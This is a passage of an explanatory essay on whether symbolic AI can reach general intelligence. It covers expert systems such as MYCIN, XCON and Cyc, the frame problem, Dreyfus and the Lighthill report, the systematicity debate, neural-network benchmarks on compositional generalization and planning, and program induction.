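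Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis, which a physician unfamiliar with its methods had picked from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and three less experienced people each prescribed drugs based on the same written summaries. Eight outside specialists then judged these prescriptions and the treatment the patients had received, without knowing who had prescribed what or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

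| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable germ |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Best Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists, on average | 55.5% | 0.4 |
| Resident (a doctor in training) | 45% | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, so it is safer to call them equal. The judges also disagreed with one another. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the judges, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked the program down. And the test covered only one part of a doctor's work, because people had already examined the patients and decided which facts belonged in the summaries.

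Even so, MYCIN's performance is some of the best evidence the symbolic approach ever produced. A few hundred written rules matched specialists on hard cases, and nobody had to know how a doctor's brain makes a diagnosis. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use, so its commercial value remained untested.

### XCON and the cost of what experts know

The first big commercial success was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordered DEC's VAX computers in parts, and some orders lacked a necessary component or included incompatible parts. An early version of XCON handled about 420 components, each with around eight relevant properties, for a total of more than 3,300 facts before any rules for combining components. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, XCON eventually configured almost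 every DEC system and saved the company $25 million a year.

Getting the rules out of the experts was slow. According to KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, DEC's specialists could explain ordinary orders, but they often remembered an exception only when they saw a plan that ignored it. Before the factory began using the program, six experts reviewed its results for 50 test orders, spending one to two hours on each. The programmers then corrected the rules and ran the orders again.

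The work continued because DEC kept changing its products. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside the company, says the program arrived from Carnegie Mellon in 1980 with about 750 rules, and that DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help before they could maintain it themselves. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) counted 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. The program was also becoming harder to change as it grew.

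XCON could handle thousands of orders without learning anything from them, so its maintainers had to learn what needed changing and update its rules themselves. DEC could afford that upkeep because the rules covered a single valuable job. Rules for everyday life would have no such limit, and no obvious customer would pay to maintain them.

### Cyc

Lenat thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense. He liked to say that a medical program given a description of a rusty car might diagnose measles. In 1984 he started Cyc at a research consortium in Texas to write down the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. He expected that once Cyc contained enough of this knowledge, it would read ordinary text and learn the rest largely by itself. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and perhaps twice as much.

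*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff found facts to write down. They took random sentences and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn. To tell which is meant, a reader has to know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff then made each fact as general as they could, for example by recording that animals have heads.

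In logic, the rule that people love their children looks like this:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, whenever a person x is a parent of y, x loves y. Lenat and Marcus show how a program could use this rule to decide whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves the daughter.
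2. Someone who sees an event knows who is doing what, so the person knows that the daughter is walking.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so this person is smiling.

Formally, the program assumes that the person is *not* smiling and derives a contradiction. The result is still only a strong argument, because nearly all of Cyc's rules are defaults with exceptions. When two arguments conflict, Cyc uses the more specific one. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, it will tentatively conclude that Fred from Vitoria speaks Basque. It also keeps separate contexts, so it can name several Jedi when asked about *Star Wars* and report that there are none in the real world.

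General rules greatly reduced the number of statements Cyc's staff had to write by hand. Recording that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair among 10,000 kinds of living things, would take about 100 million statements. The staff instead gave Cyc the biologists' family tree of species and one rule that two groups do not overlap unless one belongs to the other.

By 2023 the project had taken about 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of handwritten assertions. Liu's *Cyc* puts the total at 30 million rules and $200 million, or roughly $7 per rule. That is surprisingly cheap, but the program still could not teach itself.

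### What Cyc achieved

Cyc did have commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version that searched for suitable patients when a doctor typed a request in ordinary English. Another version, for banks, flagged possible insider dealing because an organization chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for chains of causes that might connect a genetic mutation to a disease. One ten-step chain led from a mutation to early osteoporosis and also predicted slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patients' records.

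These are sensible uses of stored knowledge, and the medical example needed more than a database search. But each also needed people to add knowledge for the job or connect Cyc to the right data. Liu concludes that there is no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc and says the company's secrecy made matters worse. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) is more favorable to writing down common sense, but it too describes the reception outside the company as lukewarm, possibly because Cyc was a closed system. Cyc never competed on the public tests that other programs took, so outsiders had little to judge it by except the company's own examples.

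In Scientific American, the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling says "Cyc was trying to turn common sense into math," which she calls "almost surely a bad idea". She accepts that stored symbols can help a program apply what it knows to a new situation, but says accuracy suffers in subjects full of exceptions. For example, some people don't love their children, and seeing something you love doesn't always make you smile.

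Lenat answered that Cyc's rules were only defaults, and that its staff could add exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions. The logic works, but the plan is less convincing because somebody has to think of each exception, and DEC's experts had trouble doing that even for computer parts.

### Too many steps to try

Even a program with the right facts has to find the few that matter. Suppose 20 rules could apply at every step of an argument and the answer is ten steps away. The program may have to examine 20^10, or about 10 trillion, sequences of rules. At a million a second, this would take four months. Each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by 20, and this rapid growth is called combinatorial explosion.

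Adding knowledge tends to slow down a simple logic program, whereas a person who learns more about a subject usually gets faster at it. If the programmers double the number of rules that might apply, from 20 to 40, there are 2^10, or 1,024, times as many sequences, and the same search takes over 300 years.

Lenat's team got around this with more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoning methods. For example, Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way in a single step, because one of these methods has already worked out all the chains from city to state to country and so on. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the team asked human experts how they avoided long chains of reasoning, and often wrote another special-purpose method.

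Cyc also had a general theorem prover that could in principle work on anything in its knowledge base. Lenat admits that the prover ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and that the team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier. The original hope was that people would supply the facts and general logic would do the reasoning, but in practice people had to supply much of the reasoning too.

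### What an action leaves unchanged

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described another difficulty, the *frame problem*. Suppose a robot carries a blue cup from the kitchen to the bedroom. A rule can state that the cup is now in the bedroom. But that rule does not logically imply that the cup is still blue, that the kitchen door is still open or that the cat is still asleep. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 changeable facts, programmers might need almost 100,000 extra statements to record what each action does not change.

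One early answer was STRIPS, a 1971 planning program. Its programmers listed the facts that each action made true or false, and the program left everything else as it was. Other researchers wanted to get the same result within logic by assuming that facts persist unless there is reason to conclude otherwise. In the 1980s Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a flaw in this approach. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a person. The obvious conclusion is that the person dies, but the logic also allowed the gun to become unloaded during the wait, because the person would then survive and the number of unexpected changes would be no greater.

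Raymond Reiter published a neat solution in 1991, with one statement for each kind of fact:

true after an action = the action made it true, **or** it was already true and the action did not make it false

This takes about 1,000 statements instead of 100,000. It also gives the right result for the gun, because waiting is not on the list of things that unload a gun.

Reiter's method largely solves the problem of describing what each action leaves unchanged, as long as someone has listed everything the action can change. Outside a toy world, that list is hard to finish. If the robot carries a tray, it also moves the cup on the tray and the coffee in the cup, and it may spill the coffee if the cat wakes up.

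The method also doesn't tell a program which of its beliefs to reconsider when it hears news. Lenat and Marcus mention that a person who learns the president is flying into town tomorrow might plan a different drive. People make this connection without checking everything they know about presidents and roads. Philosophers often call this wider question of relevance the "frame problem," and no formula for what an action changes can answer it.

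### Dreyfus on skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought difficulties like these showed that the project rested on a mistake. In *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and later in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that human expertise does not consist of following rules. A learner driver may change gear at a particular speed because an instructor said to, but an experienced driver changes when it feels right for the hill, the load and the sound of the engine, and usually can't name a rule.

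Dreyfus also argued that rules could never be enough on their own, because someone has to recognize when a rule applies. If this takes another rule, someone has to recognize when the second rule applies, and so on without end. He thought people escape this regress because their bodies, purposes and shared culture make some things stand out as important before any reasoning starts.

Many AI researchers responded angrily. Simon called the RAND paper "garbage", and Seymour Papert of MIT arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against a program, which won. Dreyfus protested that he had never said a computer could not play chess. He had written that none could yet play well, so losing embarrassed him but did not refute his argument.

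Other replies were stronger. Alan Turing had pointed out in 1950 that people may obey rules they have not yet discovered, so failing to find any is weak evidence that none exist. For example, people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. The regress is also less serious for a machine than it seems, because a computer needs no further rule to carry out its basic instructions. And MYCIN's results count against the claim that written rules can't match an expert, at least when someone else has described the patient's case as a list of facts.

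Dreyfus was largely right that people cannot write down most skills as rules about the world, but this does not stop a machine from acquiring them. A neural network recognizes a face without any readable rule about faces, although the computer running it follows exact rules for arithmetic. Dreyfus himself came to treat networks as a more promising approach. He said of the symbolic researchers in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over."

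### The Lighthill report and the funding collapses

The mathematician James Lighthill made a more damaging attack in a 1973 review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He divided the field into three parts and approved of two, practical automation and computer models that helped explain the brain and behavior. The third, the attempt to build generally intelligent robots, was supposed to connect the other two, and he judged it a failure. He blamed combinatorial explosion, and observed that programs did well only where people had given them detailed knowledge of one subject.

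The council printed replies alongside the report. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended the middle part as basic research into intelligence. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, argued that AI's main value was to the study of the mind. His reply is often credited with the first use of the name "cognitive science". McCarthy answered separately that Lighthill had missed the field's purpose, which was to study how problems can be solved by people or machines. He added that its researchers had known about combinatorial explosion from the start. In a televised debate, Donald Michie of Edinburgh defended work on robots such as Freddy, which could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts.

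McCarthy was right that Lighthill had discovered nothing new, but the problem was still unsolved. Britain limited its support to a few universities, and the US military's research agency also reduced its funding in the mid-1970s. Lighthill had complained that programs worked only with detailed knowledge of one subject. The builders of expert systems adopted this as their method, choosing one subject and supplying the knowledge.

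This brought the money back, and by 1984 some researchers were worried about how much there was. In *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), a record of a conference panel, Drew McDermott described "deep unease" among people who had worked in AI for more than about four years. They feared that inflated expectations would end in disaster, though he thought a complete collapse was unlikely.

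The fall began in 1987, when companies found that ordinary machines could do the same work as the more expensive computers designed for Lisp, the main language of symbolic AI. The US military agency cut its spending again, and Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the expert systems movement, had answered doubters in 1988 with a book about companies that saved money with such programs. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter* also stresses that XCON worked, and attributes the collapse to upkeep, hardware prices and broken promises to governments.

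The two collapses are evidence about the forecast, but only weak evidence about whether symbolic AI could work in principle, because funders can lose patience with a sound idea. Both times, researchers had impressive programs for narrow tasks, expected to extend them to much wider ones, and found that the work grew faster than the results.

### What language models learned from text

Lenat had good reason to think that nobody could get common sense from reading alone, because people rarely write down what everyone knows. Lenat and Marcus point out that a web search for whether people believe that cats can breathe finds millions of pages about related questions and none about this one. When they asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, it got the answer wrong.

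But language models turned out to learn a great deal of what their training texts leave unsaid. One standard test uses sentences like the one about the horse and the barn, in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing. Three years later, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a language model that scored 90% on a well-known set of these sentences. It scored 79% on a harder set, from which they had removed many clues that come from words often appearing together. People scored 94% on the harder set. So some of the model's apparent common sense came from word associations, but plainly not all of it, and later models have improved a lot.

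Nobody at Cyc had to explain to those models that barns have roofs. This is the kind of result that Sutton's bitter lesson predicts.

In a paper they finished a month before Lenat died, Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models. Cyc could check a language model's statements, explain the reasoning behind a conclusion, and generate millions of obvious truths for a model to train on. The model could translate ordinary sentences into Cyc's language, so people would no longer have to do it all by hand.

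They tried the translation with GPT-3, an early language model, on a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a particular date. The result "at first amazed the Cyc team", but it contained serious errors. GPT-3's version said that the date, rather than a person, had touched the blue object. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Nature that the output was "absolutely garbage".

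That verdict is fair to GPT-3 but out of date as an objection to the plan, since Claude has now translated the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Checking common knowledge is harder, because no program can confirm a statement like "people usually smile when they are happy" the way Lean confirms a proof. Cyc can detect that a new statement contradicts an old one, but a person has to decide which is wrong.

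There is still demand for knowledge that people have checked. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have gaps in their knowledge, that robots lack knowledge they need for planning, and that spotting false statements still depends heavily on human experts. They want a new public resource in the spirit of Cyc, made of separate modules that people can use in practical programs. Hospitals and banks may well need such a resource because they have to know where an answer came from, but the goal is much less ambitious than Lenat's.

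Language models therefore show that a machine can have common sense without people entering it by hand. But nobody has built a symbolic program with the same knowledge, so we don't know whether it would fail. Defenders of symbolic AI can now say that entering knowledge by hand was always the bottleneck and that language models remove it. If they are right, a model could write Cyc's next billion rules, and a logic program could be tested on using them for subjects its designers had never considered. Cyc's experience with its theorem prover suggests that such a program might have too much knowledge to reason with effectively, in which case a shortage of facts would not explain its failure.

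## Can neural networks follow rules without built-in symbols?

Language models picked up much of the common sense that Cyc's staff typed in by hand. But knowing many facts is different from being able to apply a rule to every case it covers, including new ones. Symbolic programs do this easily because their rules contain variables, slots that anything of the right kind can fill. If neural networks can't learn to use variables from data, people will have to build symbols into any machine with general intelligence. Otherwise, the main argument for building them in fails.

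### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the project of explaining the mind with neural networks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Human thought is full of such pairs, a property they called systematicity.
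2. This is not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that both thoughts are made of the same parts in different arrangements, just as the two sentences are.
4. A mind that builds thoughts from reusable parts, and reasons by responding to their arrangement, is a symbol system.
5. The states of a neural network have no such parts. One unit could stand for "John loves the girl" without any unit for "the girl loves John", and nothing in the design of networks rules this out.
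6. Therefore, at the level of thoughts, the mind is not a neural network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared a mind without systematicity to a tourist with a phrase book, who can memorize one sentence without learning any of the others. Nobody knows their native language this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected animal minds to be systematic too, and bet that nobody would find a creature that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but couldn't learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

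An older argument relied on people's ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that people are bad at understanding sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that other nested sentences are easy, such as the nursery rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. But they preferred to argue from systematicity, because that argument needs only short, ordinary sentences and its premise is much harder to deny.

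They accepted that a network could be systematic if someone wired it to work as a symbol system, since networks can imitate any computer. *Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma. If networks can't explain systematicity, they are an inadequate theory of the mind, and if they explain it by running a symbol system, they only describe that system's hardware rather than offering an alternative to it.

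The third step is weaker than it looks. A symbol system doesn't have to be systematic, because a programmer could write a grammar in which "John" may appear only before the verb. Fodor and Pylyshyn got their result by also assuming that "John" and "the girl" belong to the same category and can fill either slot. A network could be systematic in a similar way if its training led it to treat the two alike. The dilemma is also more serious for psychologists than for engineers. Someone who wants to build AGI can accept a network that implements a symbol system, especially if it learned to do so without help.

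### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the fifth step, arguing that Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked networks in which a thought is a pattern across many units. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, he described how to use a tensor product to store a structured thought in such a pattern.

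A small example shows how it works. Suppose the pattern for John is (1, 2), the pattern for Mary is (3, 1), the pattern for the role of lover is (1, 1), and the pattern for the role of loved one is (1, −1). To put a person in a role, the network multiplies each number for the person by each number for the role. It then adds the results:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
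| Mary as loved one | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum: "John loves Mary" | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |

No single number in the sum stands for John, but the network can recover the lover from the whole sum. It multiplies each row by the lover pattern, (1, 1), entry by entry and adds the results. The first row gives 4 − 2 = 2 and the second gives 3 + 1 = 4. Half of (2, 4) is (1, 2), the pattern for John. "Mary loves John" uses the same four patterns but gives different rows, (4, 2) and (3, −1).

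Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that John is not really present in those four numbers. When a classical machine stores a sentence, it also stores the words, so a rule can act on them directly. In Smolensky's scheme, the parts appear only when something extracts them. This difference is real, but it isn't obvious why it should matter if the network can reliably use the parts when a task requires them.

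Smolensky's example shows that network states can have parts. But he chose the roles and the multiplication himself, so it doesn't show that a network would learn anything like them.

### Marcus's copying test

Gary Marcus tested what networks learn in an experiment first published in *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (1998). *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, gives a simple version. Marcus trained a network to return the numbers 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 unchanged, then tested it on 1111. People nearly always answer 1111, but the network usually output 1110.

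Every training number ended in 0, so all of them were even. The network had learned to copy the first three digits and to end its answer with 0. The reason lies in how backpropagation adjusts a connection:

change = step size × error signal at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

The input unit for the last digit was always off during training, so its connections never changed and the network never learned what to do when that unit came on. Training also taught the output unit for the last digit to stay off, because its correct answer was always 0. That unit's connections were adjusted according to its own errors, and the network's success at copying the other three digits didn't affect them. The output units shared some units in the middle layer, but Marcus found that this was not enough for the network to apply the rule to the last digit.

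More training on the last digit did not solve the problem. Marcus trained another network both to copy four-digit binary numbers and to invert them, turning each 1 into 0 and each 0 into 1. The network was trained to invert all 16 numbers but to copy only the even ones, and it still couldn't copy 1111.

Marcus acknowledged that 1110 fits the training data. But he argued that people see four columns of the same kind and apply one rule to all of them, while the network in effect learned four separate tasks.

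The failure depends on the network's design, however. If a single unit's activity represents the whole number, one connection of strength 1 will copy any number. A network that used the same connections for every column, as convolutional networks do across an image, would also succeed, because whatever it learned about the first column would apply to the last. Marcus would say such designs build in a variable. That seems fair, but they build in very little, and nobody has to write down the rule.

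He also argued that people have this ability from infancy. In a 1999 study, he and colleagues played seven-month-old babies two minutes of made-up sentences. Some babies heard an ABA pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and others heard an ABB pattern. The babies then looked longer when new words broke the pattern they had heard. For example, babies who had heard ABA attended more to "wo fe fe" than to "wo fe wo". Critics replied that powerful statistical learning might produce the same behavior without rules, and that the babies might have learned some of the necessary skills earlier. The study is good evidence that babies notice abstract patterns, but it can't show what mechanism they use.

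### Following new commands

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the networks that then led machine translation. They invented SCAN, a small language with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times in a row. They tried 180 network designs on each test.

| Test | Best average score |
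|---|---|
| New commands, after training on a random 80% of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after learning "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after learning "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

The networks could do more than memorize. One of them got about 93% of new commands right after training on only 4% of the language. But after learning "jump", "run" and "run twice", they could not work out "jump twice", which is almost exactly the failure Fodor and Pylyshyn had said networks might show.

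"Turn left" was easier because the action of turning left also occurs in commands like "walk left", so the networks had practiced using it in combinations. The networks still made strange errors. One got "jump right and turn left twice" correct but failed on "jump right and turn left", a mistake that a person who understood the words would be unlikely to make.

Adding combinations with "jump" to the training data raised the score gradually, to 38.3% with eight combinations and 88.4% with 32. Someone who had learned the rule would presumably need fewer examples.

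*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. The objection has some merit, because a network trained on "jump" only in isolation has little evidence that it works like "run". But *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which the networks had already been trained on "jump", "around" and "right" in other commands and only had to combine them. They did better on some tests, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules.

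### Practice on many small languages

Six years later the same two researchers got a very different result. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, first measured how people do on this kind of task, which earlier arguments had mostly taken for granted. They taught 25 people a made-up language in which words stand for colored circles:

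- "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue
- "fep" repeats the color before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red
- "blicket" alternates two colors, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green
- "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red

The participants were not told these rules. They saw 14 examples and had to produce the circles for 10 new instructions. One of the harder combinations is "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The part before "kiki" gives green, red, green, and the part after it gives blue, so the answer is blue, green, red, green.

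Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer on 100,000 sets of examples, each from a different randomly generated language. For each language, the network had to work out what the words meant from a few examples and apply those meanings to new instructions. Memorizing one language did not help, because the next one gave the same words new meanings. The training languages did not include the one that people had learned.

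People gave the correct answer 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. Lake and Baroni had deliberately included humanlike mistakes in the training data, at about the rate people make them, so the similar scores are less impressive than they seem. The network's ability shows more clearly in its most systematic version, which got every answer right when it always gave its best response.

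The method also worked on SCAN. An ordinary transformer failed on more than 99% of the "jump" combinations, while the same design trained with the new method failed on 0.22%. It had no added variables or other symbolic machinery. This is strong evidence against the view that a standard network cannot be systematic.

But Lake and Baroni's network still failed on all of SCAN's longer commands. They concluded that it can handle a new language only if that language resembles the ones it practiced on. The practice languages also came from a program that generated grammatical rules, so people supplied symbols through the training data rather than through the network's design. Children don't learn from 100,000 artificial grammars, and Lake and Baroni suggest only that children may also become more systematic with practice.

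### Stacking blocks

Planning tests are harder because a program has to follow rules through many steps while keeping track of the situation. A common one is Blocksworld, which resembles Soar's tower-building task. The program can't move a block while another is on top of it.

In a puzzle adapted from *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), block 1 is on block 4, which is on block 2. Block 3 is alone on the table. The goal is to have 2 on 1 and 4 on 3. A correct plan puts 1 on the table, moves 4 onto 3, and then moves 2 onto 1. Moving 2 first would break the rules, because two blocks are on top of it. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) explains that ordinary language models fail on puzzles with more than a few blocks because every step depends on the ones before it, so one mistake can make a later step impossible.

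In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models much harder versions, some with hundreds of blocks, along with seven other kinds of planning problem. The models had to write the whole plan without outside tools, and a separate program checked it. In a second round, random strings replaced all the meaningful names. This makes no difference to a symbolic planner, but it stops a model from relying on what it has learned about words like "stack".

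| System | Blocks, of 45 | Blocks with scrambled names | All problems, of 360 | All with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |
| Best symbolic planner | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |

GPT-3.5 scored zero partly because these problems are harder than the usual Blocksworld test, which has at most five blocks. Still, models have improved a great deal. In another test, *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), OpenAI's o3 solved 60 to 80% of the solvable block puzzles and identified all the unsolvable ones.

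The tests with scrambled names provide the best evidence. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems when the names were scrambled, so it had been relying partly on the meanings of words. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved under 6% fewer. It sometimes recognized a familiar puzzle despite the random names, which may have helped, but it did nearly as well as with the original names on the four kinds of problem it never recognized.

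Long tasks are still difficult in principle. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it has only about a 13% chance of completing 200 steps. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance is 82% for 200 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A symbolic planner that applies the rules exactly doesn't have this problem. Corrêa and colleagues found correct plans of more than 200 steps among the models' answers, including one of 1,729 steps by GPT-5, so the best models of the time were already very reliable on some problems. But the researchers didn't report how accuracy falls as the same kind of problem gets longer, which would be a more informative test.

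Symbolic planners usually solve these problems in seconds on one processor core, while a language model needs far more computing power. They are also still much better at finding the shortest plan. On problems about planetary rovers, the best planner solved 34 of 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16.

Gemini often solved block puzzles by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from scratch, a simple rule that works for any number of blocks. The model also wrote out its reasoning before answering, sometimes using tens of thousands of words or word pieces. Its scores are therefore for a network with a written record of its own steps, which is more capable than one that has to answer immediately.

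### Variables inside trained networks

A test score can't settle whether a network uses rules or only appears to, but researchers can examine the network's internal activity and change it to see what happens.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama3-70B, a language model anyone can download. They studied patterns much like the ones Marcus had played to babies. Suppose the model sees "li ti li" and then "wo fe", and has to continue. They found that it works in three stages:

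1. Early layers replace the words with something like variables, so "li ti li" becomes A B A.
2. Middle layers continue the pattern in terms of those variables and predict another A.
3. Late layers look up which word A now stands for and produce "wo".

Nobody had programmed these stages. Other studies have found similar structures. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, models doing arithmetic with long numbers form distinct internal states that resemble the steps of a calculation.

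In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) investigated why this happens. They trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns, then tested directly for variables. At the third word of the example, they subtracted the average activity for an A and added the average activity for a B, without changing any words. If the network used this activity as a variable, it should switch rules and answer "fe" instead of "wo".

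The result depended on how varied the training data were. The switch almost never worked after training on 200 examples and always worked after training on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it worked 5% of the time with two rules and 95% of the time with ten.

In another experiment, Li and Webb restricted some words to appearing only as A during training and others only as B. When they restricted every word this way, the networks still got nearly all ordinary test questions right, but the switch almost never worked. The networks had apparently learned which words go where instead of the rule. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, these networks failed if their vocabulary was 100 words but passed if it was large.

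The network's design mattered much less. Even a plain layered network without attention switched rules every time, given enough variety. This is surprising because Marcus's networks were also plain layered ones. One likely reason for the difference is that Li and Webb's network used the same learned code for a word wherever it appeared, so what it learned in one position could help in another, whereas Marcus's network had separate units for each digit. Li and Webb's test was also less severe, because all its words had occurred somewhere in training, while Marcus tested a digit that had never been switched on.

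### Learned symbols or a good imitation?

This evidence may mean that networks succeed because they learn to use symbols. The experiments on Llama and on Li and Webb's networks support this interpretation, as do the notes GPT-6 Astra wrote to itself while playing puzzle games. If so, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that systematic thought needs variables and structure, but networks can acquire both through training.

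The other reading is that networks only approximate rule-following, and most tests don't detect the difference. GPT-5's trouble with scrambled names and GPT-4's difficulty in counting to an uncommon number fit this reading better. Belle and Marcus still see "persistent challenges in reliable symbolic reasoning" in large models.

Li and Webb's results suggest that each reading is true of some networks, and that both can be true of the same network at different times. Some of their networks trained on small vocabularies began with a statistical shortcut and developed variables only long after they were getting the answers right. A large language model may well use variables for patterns that appeared in many forms in its training data and shortcuts for those that appeared in only a few. Li and Webb warn that their networks were small and reproduced only the first of the three stages found in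 Llama. It is unknown how much of a large model's reasoning works this way.

Even so, the argument that people must build symbols into a machine has lost most of its force. It depended on networks being unable to learn rules that apply to new cases, but several standard networks have now learned such rules. Exact rules may still be worth adding for long or high-stakes tasks, where a small chance of error at each step adds up.

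The dispute supports cognitive science more than symbolic AI. Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus identified an ability that early networks lacked, and researchers later used the babies' ABA patterns to find variables inside a language model. Lake and Baroni used their criticism to design better training. In each case, psychology helped researchers specify what a network should be able to do, and the network learned how to do it from examples.

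## Can symbolic programs learn for themselves?

Symbolic programs can also learn from examples, by searching for a short program that explains a few of them. This is called program induction. Its supporters want to keep the readable rules of classical AI without writing them all by hand. People supply a programming language and some starting concepts, often taken from research on young children, and the search is supposed to find the rest.

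Building symbolic programs that learn for themselves is a more promising plan for general intelligence than typing in common sense by hand. It also avoids much of the criticism in Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", because it uses search and learning, the two methods he recommends.

### Choosing between programs

Many programs can explain the same examples. After 2, 4, 8, the next number is 16 if the rule is to double each time, but 14 if the rule is to add 2, then 4, then 6. Program induction compares such rules with a formula, in which "∝" means "is proportional to":

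probability of a program ∝ 2^(−length) × probability the program gives to the examples

A program's length is the number of bits, or zeros and ones, needed to write it down. Each extra bit halves the first term, so a longer program must predict the examples better to make up for its length.

Suppose a 20-bit program reproduces the examples exactly, so it gives them a probability of 1. A 12-bit program gets some details wrong, and correcting its errors would take another 15 bits, so it gives the examples a probability of 2^−15. The two scores are:

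- 20-bit program: 2^−20 × 1 = 2^−20
- 12-bit program: 2^−12 × 2^−15 = 2^−27

The longer program is 2^7, or 128, times as probable. With fewer examples, there would be fewer errors to correct. If the corrections took only 5 bits, the shorter program's total would be 17 bits, and it would be 8 times as probable as the longer one. The formula therefore favors a more complicated rule only when there is enough evidence for it. It also penalizes memorization, because a program that lists its examples must be about as long as the list.

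In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff worked out an ideal method of learning that considers every possible program and eventually learns to predict any sequence a computer can generate. No computer can carry out the full calculation. A practical system can search only some of the programs in one language for a limited time, so its success depends heavily on who designed the language and how well.

### Learning a character from one example

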